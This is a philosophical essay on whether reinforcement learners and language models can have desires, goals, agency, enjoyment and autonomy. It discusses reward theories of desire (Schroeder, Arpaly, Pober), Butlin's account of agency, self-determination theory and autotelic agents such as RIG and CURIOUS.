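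Reward may not be the main source of language models' preferences. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points to work by Oscar Gilg on representations inside language models that seem to evaluate things and that affect which tasks a model chooses. Butlin thinks these representations owe more to the model's portrayal of a character than to later reinforcement learning. If so, we can't work out such a model's preferences from its reward function.

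### Is wanting something just treating it as a reward?

Timothy Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, and a later book with Nomy Arpaly, offer a theory on which a curious agent could have final ends without any planning. As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, to want something for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward", where P is the thing wanted. A person does this when their brain is organised so that representing P helps produce the signal that drives reinforcement learning. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, which is still there when it is switched off. People can therefore have desires even when the signal is absent, such as while they sleep.

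Arpaly and Schroeder describe an inexperienced dancer, Juan, who takes a matching step back and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile. He probably wanted it as an instance of something he wants for its own sake, such as his partner's approval.

On this theory, contrary to the objection, the agent with a novelty bonus wants new rooms for their own sake, not as a means to the bonus. Its wanting new rooms consists in producing the bonus in response to them. The agent would want the middle room of the corridor merely as a means, because that room has value only in leading to the door.

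However, final ends are very easy to have under this theory. A robot rewarded for a full battery would want a full battery for its own sake, and a robot with a built-in reward for each parcel it delivers would want parcel delivery for its own sake. If that is right, task rewards create final ends as easily as intrinsic rewards do, and having a final end doesn't make a robot any more like the child with the puzzle.

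The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* questions whether his theory is about wanting at all. In ordinary English, a reward is something a person deserves or consciously works for, but in experimental psychology it is whatever makes earlier behaviour more likely to recur, which requires no awareness. It argues that Schroeder turns a theory of learning into a theory of desire by switching between these senses. Anyone who hears that a reinforcement learner "gets a reward" and concludes that it got something it wanted is making the same switch.

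The reviewer also finds the theory's account of hunger strained. Schroeder treats a desire for food as instrumental to an unconscious desire to keep blood sugar and other quantities at their proper levels, but a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants the roll. A curious robot raises the same difficulty, because its program responds to a low count and the theory doesn't clearly determine whether the robot wants the room, novelty or low numbers in its table.

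Pober keeps the link between desire and reward learning but identifies desire with a different part of the system. The brain learns from the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it expected, a difference like the bracketed term in the Q-learning update. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with what the brain treats as a reward when it is received, whereas Pober identifies it with what the brain expects to be rewarding. In Pober's example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to please a host, and loves them. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along. Pober's version implies that she started to want them when she came to expect that she would like them.

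Pober's version fits motivation better, but it makes final ends harder to find in a Q-learner. A newly built agent with a novelty bonus would not yet want new rooms, because all its expectations are zero. Once it has learned, its expectations combine immediate reward with the value of whatever comes next. The table doesn't show whether a room with an entry of 0.9 is rewarding in itself or only leads somewhere rewarding.

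### What gives a learner goals?

Butlin (2022) asks what a system needs to have goals. A heart has a function, which it can perform well or badly, but it has no goals. The same is true of the image classifier AlexNet. It learned by comparing its answers with the correct labels, and its answer to one picture did not affect which picture came next. A reinforcement learner's actions do affect the situations it faces next, and through training it comes to act in certain ways because of the later rewards those actions lead to. Butlin argues that this kind of learning makes a system an agent.

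A learner that only chooses between puzzles and magazines isn't an agent in this sense if its choices never affect what is available later. Nor is a language model trained only to predict text, because its outputs during training don't affect its inputs. A reinforcement learner that engineers froze after training is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does.

Butlin writes that a reinforcement learner's outputs are correct insofar as they contribute to maximising reward. This doesn't establish that a curious agent explores for the bonus, because a system need not aim at what counts as success for it. A heart, for example, can succeed at pumping blood without aiming to. Instrumental behaviour also has to lead to something later. Walking along a corridor towards a room that contains a reward is instrumental, but entering the room is not, because the reward comes at once.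 Butlin's conditions leave open whether the agent's goal is to enter the room or to get the reward.

One objection to Butlin's account is that it makes agency depend on history. Suppose engineers train one network by reinforcement learning and a second to copy the first one's choices. Butlin holds that only the first is an agent, even if they behave identically. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that came into existence by chance would not be an agent at first. A critic could reasonably take this as evidence that agency depends instead on what a system is doing now.

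Hamidi and Deacon think reinforcement learning has no adequate account of agency, and that such an account has to start from the physics of how living things sustain and reproduce themselves. They also note that an artificial learner's objectives ultimately come from its engineers' design decisions. Korsgaard's distinction somewhat weakens this second point, because a goal can come from somebody else and still be a final end. Children didn't choose to find puzzles interesting, but they can still do puzzles for their own sake.

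Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model to search ahead are capable of a more demanding kind, something like acting for reasons. This fits the cases of the doors and the button, where the robot with the habit may be an agent but only the planners represent an outcome that could be their end.

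### Would it have to enjoy exploring?

In self-determination theory, intrinsically motivated people both pursue an activity as a final end and find it interesting or enjoyable while they do it. The planner that prefers new rooms may feel nothing.

Self-determination theory defines competence as a feeling, so a sceptic could say that no formula for a mechanism will ever capture it. Deterding and colleagues expect, for evolutionary reasons, that the feeling follows real improvement, but they allow for exceptions. For example, people give less weight to later rewards, a bias that is useful in some environments. Because the theory doesn't propose any such gap between felt and actual competence, they start by assuming that the two match.

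That assumption is sensible for research on people, who have both the feelings and the mechanisms. But it doesn't let us infer that a machine has a feeling because it has the mechanism. An engineer can build the mechanism on its own, and no selection process ensures that a feeling comes with it.

Butlin proposes conditions that a state must meet to be an experience that feels good or bad. It must pick out something, such as a current action or an imagined situation. It must also motivate a response that amounts to an evaluation, such as continuing the action or avoiding the situation in future. Butlin suggests, more tentatively, that it should influence action through further processing rather than directly. It must also be conscious, which the other conditions don't guarantee.

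By this standard, a reward signal in an ordinary network is a poor candidate for enjoyment. The reward arrives and changes the weights only after the network has processed its input and acted, so it has no effect on that processing. A learning-progress bonus could therefore shape a robot's behavior throughout its training without anything in the robot registering that practice is going well. Designers could change this by giving the network the reward as an input.

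A better candidate is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that rates possible future positions. Its ratings apply to imagined situations and influence the program's choice of move, even when it is no longer learning. A deep Q-network's action values seem to Butlin more like feelings of being motivated. For intrinsic motivation, we would also want an evaluation of the activity under way, because finding a future position attractive is closer to looking forward to winning than to enjoying the game.

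Some people argue that only living things that maintain themselves can have good or bad experiences, because nothing else has anything at stake. Butlin answers that animals also have good and bad experiences of events like reproduction, which don't maintain the animal, and that a machine could replicate the internal processes behind these experiences. This answer assumes that conscious experience depends only on what happens inside a system.

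### Could it accept its own motives?

Leah can write out of guilt or out of interest, but she fully endorses what she is doing only when she writes out of interest. The reward theory of desire has trouble explaining this difference, because her guilt and her interest may work through the same learning system, and nothing in that system identifies one motive as more her own than the other.

A planner with a fixed scoring rule seems able to endorse its motives, since it can judge a proposed change to them. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each new room it finds and loses 1 for each hourly report to base it misses. It finds 5 rooms a day and never misses a report, so it scores 5. If it deleted the penalty, it would find 10 rooms and miss 8 reports. Under its present rule that day would score only $10 - 8 = 2$, so it keeps the penalty.

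But keeping a motive in this way is different from accepting it. Leah might notice that only guilt keeps her at her desk and decide that guilt is a bad reason to write. She would be judging the guilt by other things she cares about, without counting the guilt itself as a reason to keep it. The robot, however, can't leave the penalty out of the sum. A designer could add a second program to rate the robot's motives, but then we would have to ask whether the robot accepts those ratings.

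Requiring this much reflection would be unfair, because a toddler absorbed in stacking blocks hasn't reviewed her motives either, and Deci and Ryan count such play as intrinsically motivated. For a toddler, autonomy must be something simpler, such as acting willingly and without pressure. A robot with a single reward is never pushed to act against its own inclination, but only because it has no other inclination. To compare it with the toddler, we would need to know what willingness adds to the absence of conflict, and neither Schroeder's theory nor Butlin's account of agency addresses this.

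### Agents that set their own goals

In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and three co-authors used the word "autotelic" for agents that learn to represent, generate and pursue their own goals. Csikszentmihalyi had used the word, which comes from the Greek for "self" and "end", to describe activities done for their own sake. Two autotelic agents are RIG, which imagines a goal and tries to reach it, and CURIOUS, which chooses among goals according to its learning progress.

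The label describes a real difference. Nobody gives these agents a list of tasks, and a robot arm that decides to put a cube in one corner, for no further purpose, is behaving more like something at play than the delivery robot is. The arm also uses its goal to guide its actions, so the case that it has an end is stronger than it is for the robot that chose doors by habit.

In reinforcement learning, "autotelic" now refers to where the goal comes from, whereas Csikszentmihalyi used it to describe an activity that is its own end. Leah might set herself a target of 500 words because she would feel guilty without one. She would have chosen the goal herself, but her motive would still be introjected.

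The reward in RIG also depends only on the result, measured by how close the current state is to the goal. The arm would get as much reward if a person put the cube in the corner for it. A child building a tower would usually object if someone else finished it.
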